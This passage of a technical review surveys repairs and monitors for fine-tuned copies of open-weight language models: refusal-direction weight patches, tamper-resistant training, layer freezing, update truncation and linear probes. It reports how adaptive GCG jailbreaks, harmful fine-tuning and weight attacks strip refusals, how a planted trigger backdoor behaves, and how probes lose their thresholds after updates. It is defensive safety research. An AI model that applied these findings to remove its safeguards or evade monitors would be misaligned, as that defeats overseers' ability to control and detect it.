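| Difference between the two | 4% | 13.6% | 8.0% | 3% |

The base model's direction cut GCG's success from 31% to 4%, while the copy's own direction cut it only to 25%. With either direction, the decoding attack in chat format succeeded more often, though still rarely. The base model's direction worked less well when the team put it into layer 14, where they had found it in the base model. GCG then succeeded 20% of the time, and the copy began to answer 1% of plain harmful requests.

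In the last row, injecting the difference between the two directions also cut GCG's success to 4%, but that copy answered more plain harmful requests than before. A patch can therefore disrupt GCG without restoring refusal, which makes a drop in GCG's success hard to interpret on its own.

According to Chhabra and colleagues, the base model's direction works better than the copy's because it responds more selectively to harmful prompts at the last token. But they measured the base model's direction at that token and the copy's at the fifth-last, so some of the advantage may come from the token position rather than the model. Measuring both directions at the last token and injecting each would settle this.

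Along each direction, layer 13 of the copy produced about a quarter less refusal signal than the same layer of the base model. Almost none of that loss came from changes to the layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have been passing on a weaker signal. SPECTRA compensates for this damage later in the network instead of reversing it.

### The complete method on five copies

Chhabra and colleagues then tested the full update, including Π, on five public copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024. The table gives attack success rates before and after the update. The last column covers harmful requests from each copy's own field.

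| Copy | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Requests in its field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 15.0% → 13.0% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% → 0% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

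The patch worked very well on Gemma-2, except that the TAP attack succeeded slightly more often on the finance copy. It worked less well on Llama-2, where the GCG attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time on the legal and finance copies. The results on requests in each copy's field are encouraging, because the team used no medical, legal or financial data to build the patch.

Including Π didn't make the medical Llama-2 copy more resistant to GCG, which succeeded 4% of the time without it and 6% with it. Π should instead help the model avoid refusing harmless requests. On 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, SPECTRA raised false refusals by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ROSI, a related weight patch, and 94 for a simple form of activation steering. But the team had also used Alpaca as the harmless data when measuring the refusal direction, and few of its instructions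 look dangerous, so harmless requests that sound alarming would be a harder test.

SPECTRA needs some fitting to each copy, so it isn't quite a single repair for many. All copies of a base model share the direction r, but the team built Π and chose α, the number of dimensions and the layer separately for each copy. An operator would need the copy's weights, a set of harmful prompts and some time for tuning.

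### One patch per model family

The patch that Han and Takahashi tested alongside their audit of public copies comes closer to a single repair. Their Safety Direction Adapter uses SPECTRA's formula without Π:

change in weights = λvvᵀW

Here v is a safety direction, measured separately for each layer of the base model, and λ is the strength. The change is calculated once, which takes a minute or two on one graphics processor for a small model. It is then saved as an adapter and loaded with the same settings onto every copy.

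The table shows the average change in points on the four axes of the audit. A fall in excess means more over-refusal.

| Copies | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 relatives of Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 copies of Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| 4 copies of Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| 4 copies of Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

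On the small Llama set, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the base model's 55.8. The small Qwen copies gained more on cyber than on safety. Before the patch, their main loss had been in excess, which the patch lowered slightly further. In both larger sets, over-refusal increased more than in the small models.

A stronger version of the patch puts one direction into every layer at full strength. On the small Qwen copies, it raised the cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered excess by 21.8 points and general ability by 12.8.

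The averages also don't show that the patch made some copies worse. Vikhr-Instruct, CyberXP_Agent and code-instruct, all from the small Llama set, lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on the average of the four axes. The cause for Vikhr-Instruct seems to be the harmless prompts used to calculate v. They included requests that look dangerous but aren't, so subtracting their average pushed the copy away from answering such requests. When ordinary Alpaca instructions were used as the harmless prompts instead, the change in excess went from −4.8 to +1.2.

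Han and Takahashi compared their patch with SafetyLock and RESTA on the eight small Llama models.

| Repair | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

RESTA did as well overall and was the only one of the three that didn't increase over-refusal. SafetyLock did badly because the copies treated with it refused so many harmless requests, as one might expect when it applies the same push whatever the prompt. The team tested it at only one strength, though, and a weaker setting might have done less harm.

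The comparison also favours the new patch, because Han and Takahashi calculated v from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and tested on the rest, while SafetyLock and RESTA used their own authors' data. The scores also depend on the judges. Han and Takahashi report that relying on one judge model instead of a majority of three could turn a safety gain into a loss in the small models. The 8.5 points are therefore reasonable evidence that the patch helps, but not a precise measure of how much.

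### Can one fix repair every copy?

Han and Takahashi envisage a library with one patch for each base model. An operator would identify the base model of its copy, load the matching patch and test the result. The hope behind such a library is that fixing a base family once will fix every copy. For that to be true, five things have to hold:

1. The copies represent refusal in much the same way as the base model.
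2. Fine-tuning has damaged refusal by a similar amount in each copy.
3. The patch doesn't harm the special skill for which each copy was made.
4. The patch reaches every operator, and every operator installs it.
5. No attacker adapts to the patch.

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuned copies share the base model's internal geometry. Zhu and colleagues found that safe and unsafe answers formed nearly the same clusters in a base model and its copies, but they illustrated this with one attention head, chosen because it was the most effective. In Han and Takahashi's small Llama set, the cosine similarity between a copy's refusal direction and the base model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. In four of the five SPECTRA copies, the refusal direction had also moved to a different layer.

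The similarity between a copy's refusal direction and the base model's is a poor guide to whether a patch will work. Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose direction had drifted far from the base model's, gained 6.5 points on the four-axis average, while Sushi-Coder, whose direction had hardly changed, gained 0.1. Copies probably share enough structure for the base model's direction to be useful, but an operator can't tell from this similarity how useful it will be.

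Fine-tuning damages the safety of copies of one base model to different degrees. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several harmless datasets. The model's average refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 5.6 points after training on maths and by 64.5 points after training on code.

A patch of fixed strength can't suit copies that fine-tuning has damaged by different amounts. RESTA cancels the damage exactly only when the patch's strength, γ, equals the distance fine-tuning moved the copy backwards along the safety vector. With γ at 0.5, a copy that moved back by 0.1 ends up 0.4 beyond the base model and may over-refuse, while one that moved back by 1.2 is still 0.7 short. Seth and colleagues saw both outcomes with a similar weight patch. It raised the refusal rate of a Llama-3.1-8B maths copy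 from 77.5% to 96.7%, above the base model's 80.3%. The rate for a Llama-3.2-3B code copy rose from 13.6% to 68.0%, still below its base model's 78.1%.

A well-adjusted patch usually preserves the copy's special skill. SPECTRA left both medical copies' scores on two medical tests unchanged, and the law and finance copies' scores changed by −2.2 to +3.3 points. Han and Takahashi tested general knowledge and reasoning rather than each copy's own task, and the small Llama base model scored only 16.9 out of 100 on that measure, so it had little ability to lose.

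The test closest to the hospital's situation gave less reassuring results. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, then tried three weight patches, adjusting the strength of each. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector to the whole model, as RESTA does, while SafeMerge changes only selected layers.

| Model | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | Medical exam score |
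|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Medical copy, unpatched | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| With task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| With RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| With SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

RESTA barely improved the result on one safety test, worsened it on the other, and lowered the copy's medical accuracy by 4 points. SafeMerge recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench without lowering the exam score. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, so a patch that is too strong can reduce safety instead of restoring it.

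None of these studies tracked the delivery of a patch to real operators. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vendor could train a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that makes an existing model imitate a safer one, which customers would then put before every prompt. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix has about 200,000 parameters, 0.003% as many as the model, so it would be easy to send. But the team tested each prefix only on the model it was trained for, not on customers' fine-tuned copies.

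Software vendors also release one patch after another, which is harder to do with models. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxic language and another against gender bias. The first cut the toxic rate on their test from 100% to 43%, but when they averaged the two prefixes, the rate returned to 100%. The best combination, which required further training on both problems, had a toxic rate of 58%.

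A patch is easiest to deliver when the developer hosts the copies, as with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because the developer can install it directly. With open weights, the developer often has no list of users. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had no contracts with the Chinese developers whose models they run. The operator of a copy of a copy may also not know which patch it needs. An operator who can't edit a copy's weights can't install a weight patch, but may still be able to steer the copy.

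**Adaptive attackers.** Han and Takahashi used fixed sets of prompts and don't claim robustness to adaptive attacks. Chhabra and colleagues ran GCG directly on the patched copies, so the search could adjust to the new weights, and the attack still succeeded 47% of the time against the finance copy of Llama-2. They think a sufficiently adaptive attack would probably get around SPECTRA. Arif and colleagues report that their patched models resisted several jailbreak methods, including PAIR, as well as the safer models they imitated did, but leave stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

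Sharing a patch also helps attackers, because anyone who obtains it can add it to the public base model and search for prompts that break the patched version. Prompts made on a base model often break its copies too, so some of the prompts found this way would probably work on many patched copies. PGP-Guard tries to avoid this by keeping each operator's changes secret, which means operators can't share them.

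### Patches and conditional misalignment

No team tested its patch on conditional misalignment, in which a copy gives harmful answers to harmless questions when the prompt resembles its training data. A refusal patch would probably not help. If a user asks the hospital's copy a harmless question on a discharge form and gets dangerous advice, the copy should give a better answer rather than refuse. SPECTRA is also designed to do very little when the request is harmless, so it would be nearly inactive in these cases.

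In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger that made copies answer harmful requests. With the trigger, attacks on the Llama-3.1-8B copy succeeded 92.7% of the time. Retraining it on the single refusal reduced this to 0%, even though that example didn't contain the trigger. The rate fell from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen, slightly below their base models' rates without a trigger. This shows that a repair can reduce behaviour that depends on a trigger. But the triggered behaviour was a failure to refuse, which is what the example trained the copies to correct.

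A finance experiment by Seth and colleagues suggests that restoring a copy's refusals may not fix its other failures. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and tested it with prompts designed to draw out unfair lending. After fine-tuning, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A weight patch then raised the copy's refusals of general harmful requests from 87.5% to 93.5%, above the base model's 91.5%. An operator who checked only those refusals would have concluded that the copy was fully repaired, but 91.7% of its lending answers still showed the bias. Adding activation steering lowered that to 83.3%. All the lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only 24 prompts and the patch may have changed a single answer.

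## Whether protections in the base model survive fine-tuning

A patch helps only the operators who hear of it and install it. If the base model's refusals could survive fine-tuning, every copy would keep them without a patch.

### What durability means

A safeguard is durable if it survives later training. It may survive one kind of training and not another, so a claim of durability should say which training it covers. For example, a base model might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests. A copy that a hospital fine-tunes on discharge summaries might still refuse 93, while a copy that somebody fine-tunes on harmful answers might refuse only 4.

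Safeguards should be held to different standards for accidental damage and deliberate removal. The hospital wants its copy to keep refusing harmful requests, so the safeguard has to survive only ordinary training and perhaps a few bad records. Somebody who wants a model without refusals can choose the data, train for as long as they like and try again if it doesn't work. A safeguard that fails against that person may still be very useful to the hospital.

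A model hardened against fine-tuning can still be weak against other attacks, including prompts that leave the weights unchanged. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two safeguards against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A simple attack that needs the weights but no fine-tuning raised the success rate on AdvBench from 4% to over 60% for TAR and from 0% to 96% for SEAM. The team counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, so a single attempt would usually succeed less often.

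### Who controls the fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can screen the customer's data, restrict which weights change, mix in safety examples and test the copy before hosting it. A publisher of open weights can recommend these steps but can't enforce them.

The publisher can't withdraw an open-weight model either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

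Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that the risk remaining after an open release depends largely on how durable the safety training is. The framework, from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes how outside security partners tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 before the company published the weights. Staging a release this way gives the developer time to find problems but doesn't make the safeguards more durable.

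Control over the training run makes a large difference to whether protections survive. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on school maths problems, some of which they replaced with harmful examples. One of their methods for preserving safety, replay, stores 250 safety examples and the safe model's output scores for them, then trains the copy to reproduce those scores while it learns maths. Another, activation matching, keeps the copy's final activations on the customer's data close to the safe model's.

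| Training method | Attack success, no harmful data | Attack success, 10% harmful | Attack success, 20% harmful | Harmless requests refused (10% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 1.3% |
| Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 14.4% |
| Activation matching | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 3.0% |

With 10% harmful data, replay lowered the maths score only from 22.4% to 20.8%. Its main drawback was that the model refused too many harmless requests that look dangerous. Activation matching caused far fewer of these refusals but failed when 20% of the data was harmful.

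The 66.0% for harmless maths data is far worse than most of the maths results in earlier sections. Alssum and colleagues started from a pretrained-only model and used 10,000 examples to teach it to refuse. Refusals learned that way may be easier to lose than those of a commercial chat model.

The hospital can use replay in its own training run, so the publisher needs only the hospital's cooperation to protect against accidental damage. Replay works against deliberate removal only where a provider runs the training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents a defence that reinforces refusal within the fine-tuning objective, and this defence has the same limit.

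### Building durability into the base model

The publisher of an open-weight model has to build in any protections before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 defences meant to survive harmful fine-tuning. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others let it learn the behaviour but make its general abilities collapse in the process.

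One approach is to simulate tampering during safety training. The developer repeatedly makes a temporary copy, trains it briefly on harmful examples and measures the result. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less:

training loss = ordinary loss(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

θ is the set of weights the developer will release, and θ′ is the same set after the simulated attack. R measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and λ is the weight given to R in the total loss. If one version of the model has an ordinary loss of 1.0 and an R of 3.0, and another has an ordinary loss of 1.2 and an R of 1.0, then with λ at 0.5 their totals are 2.5 and 1.7. Training therefore favours the second version, which is slightly worse at ordinary tasks but less harmful after the attack. TAR simulates several training steps at a time, while Booster, a related defence,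 simulates one.

Other defences disrupt the model's representations of harmful material. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful answers towards random noise, which leaves less information for later training to use in producing such answers. Vaccine disturbs the activations while the model is being trained to refuse, so that it learns to refuse even when later training shifts the activations slightly.

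SEAM defends against harmful fine-tuning by training the model so that weight changes that make harmful answers more likely also make ordinary answers worse. A customer whose data accidentally contained harmful records might then get a noticeably worse model, rather than one that had become unsafe without the customer noticing. However, Zloczower and colleagues tested only deliberate attacks.

They applied six of the defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising the StrongREJECT score by an average of 0.372 on a scale of 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In one exception, the VAA defence kept Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout,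 but that model had scored only 42.5% on general ability before the attack, compared with 66.4% without the defence.

Each defence prepares the model for a limited attack, but a real attacker sees the released weights before deciding how long to train. Casper and colleagues report that papers presenting defences often claim that the defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more. In tests by other researchers, the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps, so removing them deliberately still takes little training. These tests are weak evidence about accidental damage, because users would not fine-tune on 9,000 harmful examples by mistake.

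Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data may give longer-lasting protection, since later training can't restore knowledge that the model never had. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for whole technical fields, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and poorly for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It might therefore keep knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous out of the hospital's copy, but it wouldn't make the copy refuse to forge a prescription. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt.

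### TamperBench

Studies of these defences are hard to compare because they use different attacks and scores. TamperBench, a test suite that Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026, applies the same nine kinds of tampering to every model. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data to imitate accidental tampering, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its activations while it runs.

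The main test covers 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences built in. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model useful. They counted a model as still useful if its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth of its starting value, for example from 45% to about 40%.

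Without that condition, the benchmark would count broken models as dangerous ones. When the team looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that weak would be little help to an attacker.

Deliberate attempts to remove protections defeated them in all 21 models. For each model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while preserving the model's abilities. In a smaller test of larger models, harmful LoRA training raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so their larger size did not protect them.

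TAR was the most effective of the five built-in defences, lowering the worst StrongREJECT score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Since StrongREJECT also grades the quality of harmful answers, some of the drop may come from a weaker model writing worse answers. The team also built seven defences into three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings from the original papers. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

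The results were better against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35, and a version with CRL, an extension of Circuit Breaker, averaged 0.26. Both averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks. Even the harmless-data scores overstate the likely damage for an ordinary organisation like the hospital, because they come from the most damaging of the 40 settings, which it would be unlikely to pick.

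Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, which is more like training on a contaminated dataset than a determined attempt to remove the safeguards. After they tuned the defences' settings, Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR lowered it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the same tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82. Booster also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points. A publisher could reasonably accept a somewhat less capable model in order to protect customers from accidents, but shouldn't expect these defences to stop deliberate removal.

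### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can also freeze part of the model, so that the customer's data can't change it. The obvious choice is the part that produces refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all released in 2024.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 100 harmful examples. They then ran the fine-tuned copy and the original on the same text, and replaced the copy's activations at one layer with the original's. Replacing activations at early layers made little difference, but from a certain depth onwards the copy began to refuse again. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, refusal returned at layer 15.

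The team froze everything up to about that depth (layers 0 to 17 in Llama) and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Before the attack, all six models refused at least 91% of harmful requests. Afterwards, they each refused between 0% and 3%, about the same as without freezing.

Freezing made some answers less harmful. The team counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a standard phrase such as "I cannot", so it did not count answers in which some copies repeated the request and added that it was illegal. In OLMo-2-13B, the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe fell from 89–95% without freezing to 23–63% with it. In Llama, the share fell only from 94–98% to 89–92%.

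Freezing worked much better with fewer harmful examples. After training on five examples, Llama refused 91–96% of harmful requests with the layers frozen and 0–5% without freezing. The protection still held at ten examples but collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B kept only some of theirs. The remaining two models gave no usable results with so few examples.

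The team also mixed harmful examples with harmless ones, as might happen by accident in a customer's data. Each Llama copy below was fine-tuned on 100 examples in total, and the ranges cover three random seeds.

| Harmful examples in 100 | Refusals without freezing | Refusals with freezing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The frozen copies still learned the harmless task nearly as well as the others, so freezing is a sensible precaution against a few bad records. But the total was always 100 examples, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the number of harmful examples or their share matters more. If the number matters more, freezing might not protect a hospital with 400 harmful records out of 8,000, even though the share is the same 5%.

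### Why locating refusal doesn't protect it

Restoring the original activations at layer 15 brought refusal back, so the later layers could still produce a refusal when they received those activations. This result doesn't rule out that refusal can also be lost in the later layers.

Suppose the early layers produce a warning signal of 10 for a harmful request, the later layers multiply it by 0.8, and the model refuses if the result is above 5. The original model's result is 8, so it refuses. Harmful training reduces the signal to 2, so the result is 1.6 and the model complies. Restoring the signal to 10 restores refusal, but freezing the early layers to protect the signal may not preserve refusal, because the same training can reduce the multiplier to 0.2 instead. The result is then 2, and the model complies even though its warning signal is intact.

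Something similar happened in Llama. When the team froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack, refusal returned only after they restored the activations at layer 27 or 28. The original test had correctly found where refusal could be restored after one particular attack, but changing the training conditions moved the damage elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT, a published defence that freezes a band of middle layers. On the four models for which its developers had identified these layers, refusal rates after harmful training were 0–19%, no better than when the team froze the same number of layers elsewhere. The developers had evaluated SPPFT on ordinary instructions and backdoor data, so this result doesn't contradict their findings about ordinary fine-tuning.

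### Removing the largest parts of the update

Instead of restricting training, a defender can try to undo the harmful part of it afterwards. This differs from the patches in the previous section because it takes something out of the copy's own weight changes. The update ΔW to each table of weights is a sum of simple components, listed here in order of size:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each s is the size of a component, and u and v are lists of numbers that give its direction. Truncation removes the first few terms, in the hope that a short run of harmful training puts most of its effect into a few large components.

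In one training setup, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmful examples for three passes, with adapters only in the attention layers. Removing the two largest components brought refusal back to 76–100%, while removing two random components never raised it above 26%. The random ones were usually smaller, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that the largest ones were specifically about harm.

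The repair worked less well after ordinary changes in training. With adapters in more of Llama-3.1-8B's weight matrices, truncation restored 74% of the original refusal rate instead of 99%. With eight passes over the training data as well, it restored 35%. When an attacker knew about the repair and trained the model to withstand it, truncation restored no refusals.

The evidence is more favourable for accidental damage. In nine Llama copies trained on data that was 5–35% harmful, removing the four largest components brought refusal to 98–100% without increasing over-refusal. Removing components can also erase what the customer wanted the copy to learn. When only enough were removed to restore refusal, the copies kept just 28% of their improvement in matching the wording of reference answers, but 98% of their improvement in the probability they assigned to those answers. The hospital would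 need to check a repaired copy's summaries directly before relying on it.

### Five checks for a defence

From these failures, Lee and colleagues drew five checks for any defence based on where a behaviour appears to be located:

1. Test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Both freezing and truncation fell to 0% refusal under that test.
2. Report the range over which it works. Freezing protected Llama from five harmful examples but not from 100.
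3. Test harmless requests too. One repair raised refusal of harmful requests to 98% but also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. Compare it with a simpler change of the same size. Against attackers who had adapted to truncation, a method that adjusted the update towards safer directions did no better than shrinking the whole update by the same amount.
5. Give the defender a way to tell when it has failed. The team built a detector from 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, but it flagged only 3 of 14 copies that truncation had failed to repair.

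The first check matters most to a provider whose customers may want to remove the safeguards. A hospital training its own copy can put more weight on the second and third, because its main risks are an unknown number of bad records and a model that refuses ordinary medical questions. Both need the fifth check, because 10 of the 11 failures that the detector missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning rather than an attempt to evade the repair. Even a defender facing no adaptive attacker would therefore have to test the repaired copy's answers directly.

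## Reusing monitors on copies and new versions

A monitor checks the requests a copy receives or the answers it gives, so that the operator can block the dangerous ones. Unlike freezing and truncation, it doesn't change how the copy is made or what its weights contain. If one monitor worked on every copy, it could protect users even when fine-tuning had weakened a copy's refusals.

A linear probe is the kind of monitor that takes less compute, and it raises an alarm when a prompt's score passes a threshold. To reuse a probe made for the base model, the hospital has to run it on its own copy's activations. These activations have the same length as the base model's, so the probe will produce a score. But the score is useful only if the copy's activations still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones along roughly the same direction, and the alarm is useful only if the threshold still falls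 between the scores of the two groups.

A guard model is a separate language model that reads text and labels it safe or unsafe. It works without access to the copy's internals, so the hospital, the law firm and a company using an unrelated model can all run the same one. The drawbacks are that a second model has to run on every request, and that the guard can't detect anything the copy represents internally but doesn't write.

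Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three harmless prompts scores of −3, −2 and −1, and three harmful ones scores of −1.5, 1 and 2. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

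### Probes on models with a common origin

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its model. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the starting model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. The four starting models, which Tsatsos calls "base", are pretrained only and have had no refusal training.

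The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts with similar words. For example, a safe question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) is paired with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt left out of its training. The angles in the table show how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor.

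| Original model | AUC on the original | Change, distilled | Rotation, distilled | Change, chat | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest set is small enough that a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change in AUC extended down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow.

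A probe can still work after the direction between average safe and unsafe activations rotates, because it measures activations only along the direction set by its weights. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the probe uses only the first. In the original model, safe prompts average (0, 0) and unsafe ones (2, 0). In the successor, safe prompts still average (0, 0), but unsafe ones average (2, 1.2). The direction between the averages has rotated by 31°, but the probe's average scores are still 0 and 2.

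Real successors fell between that example and the rotation that would weaken the probe most. If rotation by an angle θ only shrank the gap between the two groups along the probe's direction, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness. The hospital therefore shouldn't use the angle alone to decide whether to keep a probe.

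### Ordinary fine-tuning and compression

Those results suggest that a probe should keep working on the hospital's copy, because turning a pretrained-only model into a chat model usually takes far more training than the hospital would do. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested a case closer to the hospital's and found many more failures. The study trained probes on two 2024 chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then compressed the models or fine-tuned them with LoRA without changing the probes.

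Compression did little harm, lowering the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After LoRA training, the AUC fell that much in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the adapter was trained on a model already compressed to 4 bits. In about 14% of the tests after fine-tuning, the AUC ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Merging the adapter into the weights instead of keeping it separate made no practical difference.

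How often the probes failed depended on what they were trained to detect. Across all the updates, including compression, large drops occurred in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. A hospital using a probe to catch leaks of patient data would therefore rely on the most fragile of these types. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Tsatsos chose a good layer for each probe, while Duan tested six fixed layers and found that the failures clustered in particular combinations of layer and subject.

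New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models fine-tuned against a probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts, and the AUC of a fresh probe stayed within about 0.01 of the original value. Duan also realigned the activations without labelled examples, which repaired all 111 tests that needed it. Fine-tuning seems to move the information a probe uses more often than it destroys it.

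### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUC can hide a serious failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0 catches the harmful prompts that scored 1 and 2 and passes all three harmless ones. Now suppose fine-tuning raises every score by 4:

| Prompts | Scores before | Scores after | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
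| Harmful | −1.5, 1, 2 | 2.5, 5, 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The harmful prompt still scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC stays at 0.89, but the monitor now flags everything. If every score had fallen by 4 instead, the AUC would be the same and the monitor would flag nothing.

Lee and colleagues found this kind of shift in the models from their layer-freezing study. They trained probes on the original models, then applied them unchanged to copies fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Across 72 tests (six models, four layers and three random seeds), the AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. But with the old threshold, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the tests, where guessing would give 50%. The more the scores had shifted, the less accurate the old threshold was (rank correlation −0.80).

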